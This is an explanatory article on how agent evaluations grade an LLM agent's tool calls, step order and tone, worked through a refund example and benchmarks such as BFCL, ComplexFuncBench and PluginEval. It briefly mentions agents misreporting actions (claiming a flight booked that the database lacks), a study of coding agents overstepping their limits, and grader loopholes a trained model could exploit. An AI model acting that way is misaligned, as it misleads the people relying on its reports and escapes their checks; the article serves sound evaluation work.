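# How evaluation tools check an LLM agent's steps, tool calls and tone

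## What agent evaluations record and how they are scored

An LLM agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several turns. Businesses use agents to handle support requests, write code and operate other programs. Older automation follows steps that a programmer set in advance. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes an agent as directing its own process instead. Two runs of the same job can therefore take different routes, which an operator cannot predict from the instructions alone. To evaluate an agent, the operator gives it a job, logs everything that happens and scores the log. For a support agent, the operator usually wants to know whether it took the required steps, called its tools with the right values and wrote in the tone specified in the instructions.

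### A refund, step by step

Suppose an angry customer wants 84 dollars back for order 4471, a lamp that arrived broken. This example adapts a task from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026. The shop expects its agent to use all four of its tools: `verify_identity`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`. The agent must verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and no refund may exceed 100 dollars. Its messages should be "warm, plain, no blame".

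The model inside the agent produces only text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. Instead, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a function and states its arguments, such as `process_refund` with order 4471 and amount 84. The shop's software runs the refund and sends back the result. The model then requests another tool or writes its reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* presents this as a contract between application and model. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the tool's code.

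That description is the tool schema. Anthropic's *Define tools* says a schema consists of the tool's name, a plain-text explanation of what it does and when to use it, and a list of required and optional parameters with their types. The schema for `process_refund` might specify an order number as text and an amount as a number. It constrains the form of a call far more than the content. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that needs a location. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, one model may ask where the user is, while another may fill in New York. New York satisfies the schema even if the user lives elsewhere, just as refunds of 48 and 84 dollars both satisfy the schema for `process_refund`.

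The system prompt is text a developer writes for the model to receive before the conversation starts. The shop would put its refund procedure and tone instruction there. Anthropic's software joins this text to the tool schemas, so the model receives both as one document. The document influences the model's behavior but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a line telling Claude always to call a tool first makes tool calls more likely, but guaranteeing one requires a separate setting that some models don't accept.

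In a run that goes well, the customer complains and the agent makes these four calls:

| Step | Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity` | order 4471, customer's email address | identity confirmed |
| 2 | `fetch_policy` | refunds, damaged goods | full refund, up to 100 dollars |
| 3 | `process_refund` | order 4471, 84 dollars | refund processed |
| 4 | `send_confirmation` | order 4471 | email sent |

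It then closes with a message such as "I'm sorry the lamp arrived broken. Your 84 dollars are on their way back to you."

### The terms of an evaluation

Anthropic uses "task" to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In this example, the inputs are the customer's complaint and the shop's initial database contents, and the criteria are the conditions an attempt has to meet. Each attempt at the task is called a trial, or run. Evaluators conduct several trials because a model's output varies from one to the next.

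A trace is the complete record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply. Anthropic also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory". Husain and Shankar (2025) warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that vendors of monitoring software define traces differently. The final state, which Anthropic calls the outcome, is what the database or other environment contains when the trial ends. The final state may not match the trace. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

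A grader scores some aspect of a run. One task can have several graders, and a team may weight their scores or treat some graders as gates, which means that failing one fails the whole run. The scores reflect both the model and its surrounding software, so a change to either can change them.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code can check whether a call occurred, whether an argument equals a certain value, or what the database holds. Code graders are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but they may reject valid answers that their author did not foresee. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent, partly because a grader marked 96.12 wrong when the reference answer was 96.124991…. A researcher also found ambiguous tasks and tasks whose results nobody could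 reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after these faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades a trace against written criteria. It can handle free-form text and answers that nobody listed beforehand, but it costs more than a code check and may return different verdicts on the same trace. A team also has to compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on it. Husain and Shankar say a judge needs more than a hundred labelled examples and weekly maintenance. They would build one only for failures that persist after a team has fixed its prompts.

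Human experts supply the verdicts that an LLM judge should reproduce, but they are slow and expensive, so few teams can have them read every run. Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give a single domain expert the final say, because a team with several reviewers has to measure and settle their disagreements.

### Four runs and the checks that catch them

Suppose the agent attempts the refund four times. Run A is the run in the table above, which has no errors. In Run B, the agent refunds the 84 dollars and only afterwards verifies who the customer is. In Run C, it swaps two digits and refunds 48 dollars. In Run D, it makes every call correctly but then writes, "If you had opened the parcel on the day it came, this would have been quicker."

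| Check | Run A: correct | Run B: identity verified late | Run C: 48 dollars | Run D: blames customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four calls present | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Refund at most 100 dollars | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Refund argument equals 84 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Database shows 84 dollars refunded | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Identity verified before refund | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
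| Messages follow tone instruction | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

Anthropic's original, purely illustrative example requires certain calls, a refund of at most 100 dollars and a database entry showing that the refund went through. Run C would pass even though it refunds the customer 36 dollars too little, because the cap only prevents overpayment. To catch the error, the test author has to specify the correct amount, either in a reference call (a tool call marked as correct) or in the expected final state.

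Run B and Run A leave the database in the same state. The customer was genuine, so the late check did no harm, but an impostor would have received the money before the check. Only the order of steps in the trace shows the mistake. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar limit in *τ-bench*, their customer-service benchmark, which compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's replies for required information. An agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in banking, uses the trace to judge completion. A final database query would strengthen the evidence that an action took effect, but alone it would miss the order of actions and any disclosure of confidential information to a caller, which leaves the database unchanged.

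Anthropic advises against checking for an exact sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not think of. The advice makes sense for `fetch_policy`, which the agent could safely call before or after the identity check. But the shop should still test for Run B's mistake, because the identity rule requires steps to happen in a certain order.

Run D passes every check on calls and data. It would probably also pass a filter for rude words, because the sentence about the parcel contains none. A person or an LLM judge has to read that sentence to recognise the reproach.

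The difficulty of these checks depends on what a run can be compared with. A tool call can often be compared with a correct value, such as 84 for the refund, though some arguments, such as the wording of a confirmation email, have no single correct value. Code can check a workflow against a rule if someone has stated the rule precisely. Tone can be compared only with people's judgement, and two readers may disagree about whether a particular sentence is "warm, plain, no blame". Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. They would agree on the size of the refund but might not agree on warmth, and a tone grader can hardly be more certain than the people whose verdicts it has to match.

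### Wrong verdicts

A false pass is a run that the grader passes but an expert would fail, such as run C under the 100-dollar cap. A false fail is a run that the grader fails but an expert would pass, as happened with the rejected 96.12. Rates are more useful than counts here. The false-pass rate is the share of bad runs that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good runs that it fails.

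A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error: missed violations and good responses wrongly flagged. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 good responses. Judge B missed 36 violations and wrongly flagged 69 good responses. Because good responses are much more common than violations, Judge B has the higher accuracy, about 90 percent against 85, even though it missed nearly twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of violations caught and the share of good responses passed, which gives 0.81 for Judge A and 0.75 for Judge B. A team that has to read every flagged response by hand might still reasonably pick Judge B, because it flags fewer.

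When graders score on a scale, evaluators often report correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It does not measure whether the scores match. If people rate three messages 1, 2 and 3 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the judge rated every message two points higher.

### Success on every attempt

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will reliably handle the same request from thousands of customers. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 75 percent chance of success on each of three independent attempts, pass^3 is 0.75 cubed, or about 0.42. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so pass@3 for the same agent is about 0.98. Pass@k can be the right measure for a coding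 tool whose user needs one working answer, but not for an agent that handles refunds, because each customer gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k for a task, an evaluator runs *n* trials, counts the *c* successes and computes

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. Six successes in eight trials give 20 groups of three out of 56, or about 0.36. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

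Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it equals an agent's overall success rate raised to the power *k* only if every task is equally hard for the agent. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, a model since overtaken, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt. The eighth power of 0.61 is about 0.02, but the measured pass^8 was around 0.25, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic points out that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together, and the result then reflects the test setup more than the agent.

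Harder successors of the same benchmark still use pass^k. It is the primary metric of the 97-task banking version described in *Learning on the Job* (2026), where code grades all but one of the tasks without an LLM judge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists a top score of 51.3 percent, for Qwen3.8 Max, in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people read 100 conversations and pass 95 of them. An LLM judge that passes all 100 agrees with the people on 95, which sounds excellent, but it has caught none of the five bad conversations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

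$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if both raters kept their overall rates of passing and failing but handed out the verdicts at random. Here $p_o$ is 0.95. The judge always passes and people pass 95 percent of the time, so $p_e$ is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, which is also 0.95. Kappa is 0.

Another judge fails five conversations, three of them correctly. It wrongly fails the other two and passes two that people failed, so raw agreement is 96 percent, only one point higher. But $p_e$ falls to 0.905 and kappa rises to 0.58. A kappa of 1 would mean complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

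Raw agreement also overstates the reliability of real judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons in which experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. A judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out ties. If there were only two verdicts, equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same answers and reached an average kappa of 0.118, while a common minimum for human annotators is 0.60. In one category the models agreed on a high percentage of answers, but only because all three nearly always gave the label "false".

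A judge with a low kappa may still be useful, because kappa also depends on how common bad conversations are. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad conversations and wrongly fails 5 percent of good ones. If half of 1,000 conversations are bad, its kappa is 0.85. If only 20 are bad, the same error rates give a kappa of about 0.40. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash as judge had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading, but −0.01 on *environment integrity* and −0.02 on *resource exhaustion*, which were both rare violations.

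For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the raw agreement percentage alongside the chance-corrected figures. Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose a judge at all, because correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the correct labels are known. Their argument is stronger for a refund amount than for tone, because a tone label is one reader's opinion.

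## Comparing a tool call with a reference call

When a test author knows that the agent should call `process_refund` for order 4471 with an amount of 84, code can compare the agent's call with that reference call. A plain text comparison would be too strict, because `process_refund(order="4471", amount=84)` and `process_refund(amount=84, order="4471")` are different strings but the same request. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares abstract syntax trees instead. A syntax tree is the structure that a parser extracts from code. For a tool call, it holds the function's name and each argument's name and value. The comparison ignores spacing, and it also ignores argument order because the checker stores arguments by name.

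The first version of BFCL introduced syntax-tree matching for single and parallel calls. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the March 2026 package, lists three later additions: functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, conversations of several turns, and a fourth version that covers web search, memory and sensitivity to format. The multi-turn tests use state checks instead. The matching rules for single-turn calls are easiest to follow in code, so the steps below come from a port of the version 3 checker in Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit from Meta.

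### The syntax-tree check, step by step

Suppose the schema of `process_refund` requires an order number (text) and an amount (a "float", a number that may have decimals), and allows an optional currency (text). The test author lists the accepted values for each parameter: "4471" for the order number, 84.0 for the amount, and "USD" or an empty string for the currency. The empty string means that the agent may leave the parameter out.

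The checker stops at the first failure and reports its type.

1. **Parse the call.** Python's own parser turns the agent's text into a function name and named arguments. Text that does not parse fails. Arguments without names get lost at this point, so `process_refund("4471", 84)` parses as a refund with no arguments and fails later.
2. **Count the calls.** If the test has one reference call, two calls fail.
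3. **Match the function name.** It has to be identical.
4. **Look for required parameters.** Every parameter that the schema marks as required has to be there.
5. **Look for unexpected parameters.** Each argument has to appear both in the schema and in the author's lists. If the author forgot to list a parameter that the schema allows, an agent that uses it fails.
6. **Check the type.** A whole number may stand in for a float, but a float may not stand in for a whole number.
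7. **Check the value.** It has to be one of the accepted values. For text, the checker ignores upper and lower case, spaces and most punctuation.
8. **Check what the agent left out.** An omitted parameter passes only if its list contains the empty string.

For the refund, these rules give the following results:

| Agent's argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| amount 84 | pass | the checker converts 84 to 84.0 |
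| amount 84.0 | pass | equals the accepted value |
| amount "84" | **fail** | text where the schema wants a number |
| amount 48 | **fail** | correct type, wrong value |
| no currency; list is "USD" or empty | pass | the author marked it as optional |
| no currency; list is "USD" only | **fail** | the author did not mark it as optional |

The verdict on "84" is debatable because some payment software rejects text where a number is required, while some converts it to a number. If the software converts it, the customer gets the right refund and the verdict is a false fail. Adding "84" to the list after 84.0 would not help, because the type check runs before the value check and uses the type of the first entry. The value 84.0 would fail too if the schema declared the amount as an integer, although it is the same sum of money.

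The rule for text has the opposite weakness. The checker deletes spaces, commas, full stops, slashes, hyphens and a few other marks before comparing. According to a comment in the code, this is so that a model isn't marked wrong for writing "April 1 2024" where the test author wrote "April 1, 2024". But "1/12/2024" and "11/2/2024" both become 1122024, so the checker treats 12 January and 2 November as the same date. The error would be worse for a shop whose schema declares amounts as text, because "84.00" would match "8400". Test authors can avoid both problems by declaring amounts as numbers and writing dates in a format with a fixed number of digits.

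### Parallel calls and tests that call for none

An agent can issue several calls at once, for example when a customer has broken lamps from two orders. The order of the calls in the message usually doesn't matter. For such tests, BFCL's checker first compares the number of agent calls with the number of reference calls. It then matches each reference call in turn with the first unused agent call that passes all the steps above. If any reference call has no match, the whole test fails.

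A checker that pairs each call with the first match it finds can fail a correct run. Suppose the customer wants two confirmations, and the first reference call accepts either email or text message, while the second accepts only email. The agent sends an email and then a text message, which satisfies the request. The checker pairs the email with the first reference call, has only the text message left for the second, and fails the run. Such cases require overlapping lists of accepted values, so they are probably rare, but longer lists make them more likely.

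The count check can also hide what a model can do. *Reasoning through Exploration* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from running BFCL's official scoring script on 17 models, including OpenAI's o3. o3 scored 88.5 percent on tests that offer several functions and need one call, but zero on every category of parallel calls. GPT-4o reached 90 percent on the basic parallel tests. A model that picks single calls this well is unlikely to get an argument wrong in every parallel test. More plausibly, o3 issued its calls one at a time or in a format that the script did not accept. An evaluator who sees a zero like this should read the traces before concluding that the model is incapable.

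Some BFCL tests have no reference call because none of the available functions fits the request, as when a customer asks the refund agent for tomorrow's weather. The agent passes if its output contains no tool call, and the checker treats output it cannot parse as containing none. An attempted refund call with a missing bracket therefore passes, even though the agent should not have tried to make a call. In companion tests, where at least one function does fit the request, the agent passes if it calls any function with any arguments.

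These loopholes matter more when developers use the check as a training reward. Hao and colleagues give a model a reward of 1 if its call matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. On requests that need no tool, the model earns the reward if its answer follows the required reasoning template and does not parse as a call. The researchers acknowledge that this reward may be too rigid for tasks that deserve partial credit.

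### Pairing calls and then relaxing the match

Exact matching gets harder to justify as tasks become longer and arguments more varied. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 travel tasks that use functions from Booking.com, with about five calls per task. An agent might search for "NY" where the reference call has "New York". The benchmark's procedure accepts such variants in three stages.

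The comparison begins with a format check, which tests whether the function exists, the required parameters are present, and their types are correct. If the call fails this check, the agent gets a specific error message and can try again.

The procedure then decides which agent call to compare with which reference call. It writes each call as a string and uses a small language model to convert the string into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If the agent's first call has a similarity of 0.90 with reference call 1 and 0.85 with reference call 2, and its second call has 0.88 and 0.40, matching the most similar pair first would leave the other pair at 0.40, for a total of 1.30. The Hungarian algorithm picks the pairs at 0.85 and 0.88, for a total of 1.73. Unlike BFCL's checker, this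 method considers all the pairs together, but it matches calls by how similar their text is, not by whether they are correct.

Each pair then goes through up to three comparisons, and a match in any of them is enough:

- *Exact match.* The two calls are identical.
- *Same result.* Both calls return the same response. A hotel search for one adult equals a search that leaves out the number of adults, if one is the default.
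- *LLM judge.* GPT-4o reads the conversation, the function descriptions and both calls, and decides whether they mean the same.

If a call matches a reference call, the agent receives the stored response to that reference call; otherwise, it gets a general error message. Reference calls that the agent has not yet made stay on the list for the next step.

Comparing results works well for searches, which make up most of these tasks, but it would be dangerous for the shop. `process_refund` returns "refund processed" whether the agent refunds 84 dollars or 48, so Run C, which swapped the digits, would pass. An evaluator should compare results only for tools whose response depends on every argument that matters. An evaluator also would not want to issue real refunds just to compare their results.

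The judge's prompt has a similar gap. It includes `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` as an example of equivalent calls, to show that parameters may come in any order. These calls are equivalent because addition gives the same sum either way, but swapping the arguments in a transfer between two accounts sends the money in the wrong direction. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often their procedure agrees with people, so the size of these risks is unknown.

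### A judge bound to the reference call

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) also uses an LLM judge, but gives it a narrower job. The benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese; 2,500 need a tool, and 500 are designed to trigger an incorrect call. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the user's request, the agent's calls and the reference calls. It may use the request only to interpret whether two arguments mean the same thing. It may not add its own requirements or accept a call merely because it looks plausible.

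The judge first compares tool names, which must be identical. It then sets aside pairs in which one side has no arguments and records them separately. For the remaining pairs, it decides whether the arguments mean the same thing and gives a short reason. It accepts aliases, formatting differences and equivalent numbers, but is stricter about time. A range of several days does not match a single date in the reference.

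Three people then reviewed the judge's verdicts on 300 cases:

| Judge's verdict | Cases | Share that each of the three reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95%, 99%, 95% |
| Required call missing | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Call where none was wanted | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Wrong arguments | 100 | 93%, 92%, 88% |
| All | 300 | 96%, 97%, 94% |

Cohen's kappa lies between 0.92 and 0.96, far above the values for most judges in the previous section. This is partly because a third of the cases were missing or unwanted calls, which code could have found by comparing names. The verdicts on arguments are a better test of the judge. When it reported wrong arguments, reviewers disagreed in 7 to 12 percent of cases, which suggests that it wrongly fails more calls than it wrongly passes. The reviewers were checking verdicts that the judge had already given, and people tend to find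 an answer reasonable when they see it first. Agreement would probably be somewhat lower if reviewers labelled the calls without seeing the verdicts.

The reviewers assessed only whether the judge had applied the reference correctly. Xu and colleagues examined whether the reference itself was right on another 300 cases, and reviewers accepted the reference arguments in 96 to 98 percent of those that needed a tool. In the remaining 2 to 4 percent, an agent that makes the right call will fail even if the judge applies the reference correctly.

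The benchmark counts a request that needs a tool as solved if the agent made every required call with correct arguments, so an agent that also called some other tool can still pass. The judge first compares sets of tool names, which doesn't reveal a second refund for the same order. A later stage may catch it, depending on how the judge reads the arguments, so a shop would want to count refunds in code.

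An evaluator can also have a model do the whole comparison. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, prompts an LLM judge to apply the rules of BFCL's fourth version and return 0 or 1. The prompt tells the judge to be strict about function names but lets it accept a missing parameter that is "clearly an optional parameter implied by context". BFCL's code decides whether a parameter can be missing by checking a list for an empty string. It is hard to see what the evaluator gains by using a judge instead of code for arguments like order numbers and amounts.

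### From matches to scores

Once a grader has decided which calls match, there are several ways to turn the matches into a number. The strictest is all-or-nothing accuracy:

$$\text{all-or-nothing accuracy} = \frac{\text{tests in which every call matches}}{\text{all tests}}$$

Argument accuracy gives partial credit for each correct value:

$$\text{argument accuracy} = \frac{\text{reference arguments the agent filled correctly}}{\text{all reference arguments}}$$

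Precision and recall count calls. Let $m$ be the number of agent calls that match a reference call in both name and arguments, $e$ the number of extra agent calls and $u$ the number of reference calls that the agent never made. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision falls when the agent makes calls it should not have made, recall falls when it omits calls, and F1 combines the two. A call with a wrong argument lowers both precision and recall, because it is an extra call and leaves a reference call unmade.

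Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, the documentation of an open-source evaluation library, describes both kinds of score. Tool-call accuracy is all-or-nothing and requires the reference order, whereas tool-call F1 ignores order. The documentation recommends the softer F1 while a team is still building and revising its agent. One of its examples gives the wrong F1. The agent makes both expected calls and a third to an air-quality tool, and the printed score is 0.67. That is the precision (two out of three), but recall is 1, so F1 should be 0.80. It is worth working out a few scores by hand before setting a pass mark.

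The refund agent shows how far the scores can diverge. Its reference has four calls with seven arguments in total. Runs A, B and C are from the previous section. In Run E, the agent does everything right but looks up the refund policy twice. In Run F, it doesn't send the confirmation email.

| Run | All-or-nothing, any order | All-or-nothing, in order | Argument accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
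|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: identity verified late | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: 48 dollars | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E: policy looked up twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| F: no confirmation email | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

In Run C, three of the agent's four calls match reference calls. The agent's refund of 48 dollars is extra and the reference refund of 84 dollars is missing, so precision and recall are both 3/4. Six of the agent's seven arguments are correct, which gives 0.86.

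None of these columns ranks the runs as the shop would. Argument accuracy is the same whether a customer is 36 dollars short or didn't get an email. All-or-nothing accuracy penalizes a harmless second policy lookup as much as a wrong refund. F1 ranks Run C last, but only because it counts a wrong argument twice, and it gives Run B a perfect score despite the late identity check. A metric that compared only tool names would give Run C a perfect score too. The shop would do better to make a correct refund call a pass/fail requirement and use F1 to track the other calls.

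Over a whole benchmark, the choice of score can change which model comes out ahead. Zhong and colleagues report a success rate per task and a call accuracy that pools the calls of all tasks:

$$\text{call accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

where task $i$ has $n_i$ calls, $c_i$ of them correct. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 61.0 percent of tasks and GPT-4o 60.5 percent, but GPT-4o had the higher call accuracy, 80.6 percent against 79.3. Pooling gives long tasks more weight. The figures also show that errors cluster. If each call had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, an agent would complete only about a third of tasks with five calls. The actual rate is nearly twice as high, partly because some tasks are much easier than others and partly because agents can correct a call after an error message.

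An argument error rate also depends on whether its denominator includes requests in which the agent skipped a required call, because an agent cannot get the arguments wrong in a call it never makes. In PluginEval, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of argument errors among five models, at 17.1 percent of the requests that needed a tool, compared with 18.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 missed a required call in 33.7 percent of those requests. Among the requests in which each model made every required call, the argument error rate was about 26 percent for GPT-5.4 and 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

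According to Gorilla's documentation, BFCL counts any category that a user did not run as zero in its overall scores, so a team that runs only the parallel tests will get an overall score that means very little.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All these scores depend on the reference, and its most common weakness is an incomplete list of accepted values. If the list for currency contains only "USD", then "US dollars" fails, even though a person would accept it and the payment software might too. The author can add the missing value, but only after someone notices the false fail. If the shop controls the tool, it is better to have the schema allow only three-letter currency codes. The agent then has fewer ways to write the currency, so the list can be complete.

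Automatically produced reference calls can still be wrong, because a call can satisfy the schema and run without an error but return something the user did not ask for. Xu and colleagues had several models propose calls, ran the calls, and had another model check whether each result answered the request. Removing that last check raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 78 percent.

Free-text arguments are harder to compare because no list can hold every acceptable wording. If `send_confirmation` took the text of the email as an argument, exact matching would fail nearly every run. Ragas can measure string similarity instead, but similar strings can differ in an important detail. "Refund of 84 dollars sent" and "Refund of 48 dollars sent" differ in two characters out of 25, a similarity of 0.92 if each changed character counts equally. "We have returned your $84" is correct but would score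 much lower. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) replaces such arguments, and values that depend on an earlier call, with placeholders to exclude them from the comparison. Differences in wording then don't affect the score, but the text of the email needs a separate grader. The benchmark also reports separately whether the functions and parameter names are right and whether the entire call is identical, so a reader can see how much of the loss in score comes from values.

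The third difficulty is that an agent can often reach the same result by several routes. Zhong and colleagues removed the alternatives. Their annotators chose the shortest sequence of calls as the reference, took away tools with overlapping functions, and deleted search results that would have allowed a different next step. If a search for New York returned several location codes, for the centre, the airports and the sights, they kept only one. Even so, most of the models they examined in detail took more steps than the reference. The pruning makes the tasks possible to grade, but it also makes the environment tidier than the one in which a deployed agent works.

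A shop cannot prune its customers' requests in this way. If an agent refunds order 4471 in two payments of 42 dollars, the customer receives the full 84, but a comparison with the single reference call finds one call missing and two extra. The test's author could add the split refund as a second accepted answer, but might equally want to forbid it, since two payments can each stay under a limit that one would exceed. Someone has to write down which rule the shop wants, because it can't be inferred from the reference call.

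## Judging tool-call arguments without a reference

Someone has to write a reference call before the test. When a real customer complains about a broken lamp, nobody has worked out the right refund call in advance, so code has nothing to match the agent's call against. According to LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, the guide to the evaluation product LangSmith, live runs lack the reference outputs that prepared examples can include. Anthropic also lists the lack of ground truth as a drawback of monitoring an agent in production.

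Without a reference, code can still test whether a live call fits the tool schema and, in most cases, whether it ran without an error. Checking whether the conversation supports each argument is harder and usually takes an LLM judge.

### What schema validation lets through

Developers commonly write tool schemas in a language called JSON Schema. The documentation on the JSON Schema website shows how to restrict a number by type, range and multiple. The shop could therefore require the refund amount to be a number from 0.01 to 100, in whole cents, and the order number to be text of four digits. A validator, the code that compares a call with its schema, would give these verdicts:

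| Proposed refund | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| order "4471", amount 84 | pass | correct refund |
| order "4471", amount 48 (Run C) | pass | 48 is a number in the allowed range |
| order "4417", amount 84 | pass | four digits, although it is another customer's order |
| order "4471", amount "84" | **fail** | text where the schema wants a number |
| order "4471", amount 840 | **fail** | above the maximum |
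| order "4471", no amount | **fail** | required parameter missing |

No general rule about the form of an amount can tell 84 from 48. In *JSON Schema*, a draft of the standard, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) state that a validation rule must not depend on anything besides the schema and the input, so a validator cannot look up what the lamp cost. The draft leaves checks against outside data to separate software. Such a check is easy to write for the refund, because the software only has to compare the amount with the price of order 4471 in the shop's database. Many other arguments, such as the reason for a return or the choice between two replacement lamps, have no database field to compare with.

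Some providers enforce the schema while the model is writing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a setting that guarantees the output has the required keys and only permitted values, but warns that the output "can still contain mistakes". The setting requires every parameter, although a developer can allow an empty value. If the input has nothing to do with the schema, the model may invent values to fill it, and those values would pass validation.

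Checking for technical errors adds little in Run C. Microsoft's Tool Call Success grader, part of its Foundry evaluation software, looks for technical errors and exceptions. AgentScope provides a similar grader in OpenJudge, an open-source collection of graders, and states that this grader does not evaluate business correctness. Both would flag a payment service that timed out, but not a 48-dollar refund that the service processed normally.

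### How a judge scores an argument

Microsoft's Tool Input Accuracy grader gives an LLM judge the conversation, the agent's response and the tool definitions. The judge passes the call only if every argument meets six criteria. Four of them concern types, formats, required parameters and unexpected parameters, which code can mostly check. The other two require judgment about whether the conversation supports the value (groundedness) and whether the value is appropriate. AgentScope's equivalent also returns a single pass or fail. It agreed with human labels on 75 percent of 20 samples, compared with 95 percent for the grader that looks for technical errors. With so few samples, the true agreement on arguments could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent.

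Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) introduce a larger test, FC-RewardBench, in *ToolRM*. It contains 1,500 single-turn requests from BFCL, each with a correct call and a wrong one. To get realistic mistakes, they ran 25 models on the requests, kept the calls that differed from the reference, and sampled one per request. In 650 cases the wrong call has a wrong parameter value, such as 5 players instead of 6. Schema validation would miss most of the errors, because only about 8 percent are the kinds it can catch: missing required parameters, wrong types, unexpected parameters or malformed output.

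All six LLM judges that Agarwal and colleagues tested picked the correct call more than 80 percent of the time. But the judges saw the correct and incorrect calls side by side, which is easier than live grading, where a judge sees only one call. A different paper with the same short title, *ToolRM* (2025), criticises the benchmark for covering only single turns and for using wrong calls that strong graders can spot too easily.

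Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, put judges in a position closer to live grading. The judge receives the request, the most recent tool calls and their results, the descriptions of the function and the parameter, and one proposed value. It then has to answer whether this is the correct value. For an LLM judge, the score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

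$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. A threshold turns the score into a verdict.

### The derivation gap

A correct value does not have to appear in the text that the judge reads. Ma and colleagues distinguish five derivation paths, which they assign by matching text. A value takes the first path in this list that fits:

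| Path | Where the value comes from | Example for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | the part of the dialogue that the judge receives | order number 4471, typed by the customer |
| History-only | the full history, but not the judge's part of it | 84 dollars, near the end of a long tool result |
| Format | the history, after a change of format | "2026-12-01", from "1 December 2026" |
| Default | a default stated in the schema | currency "USD" |
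| No source | no match; the agent may have inferred it | reason "transit damage", from "it arrived broken" |

The history-only path exists because software often shortens a judge's input. In this study, the input included only the last few steps, with each tool result cut to its first 1,000 characters. Deployed agents make similar cuts. For example, OpenAI's software for building agents includes a trimmer for tool outputs longer than 500 characters.

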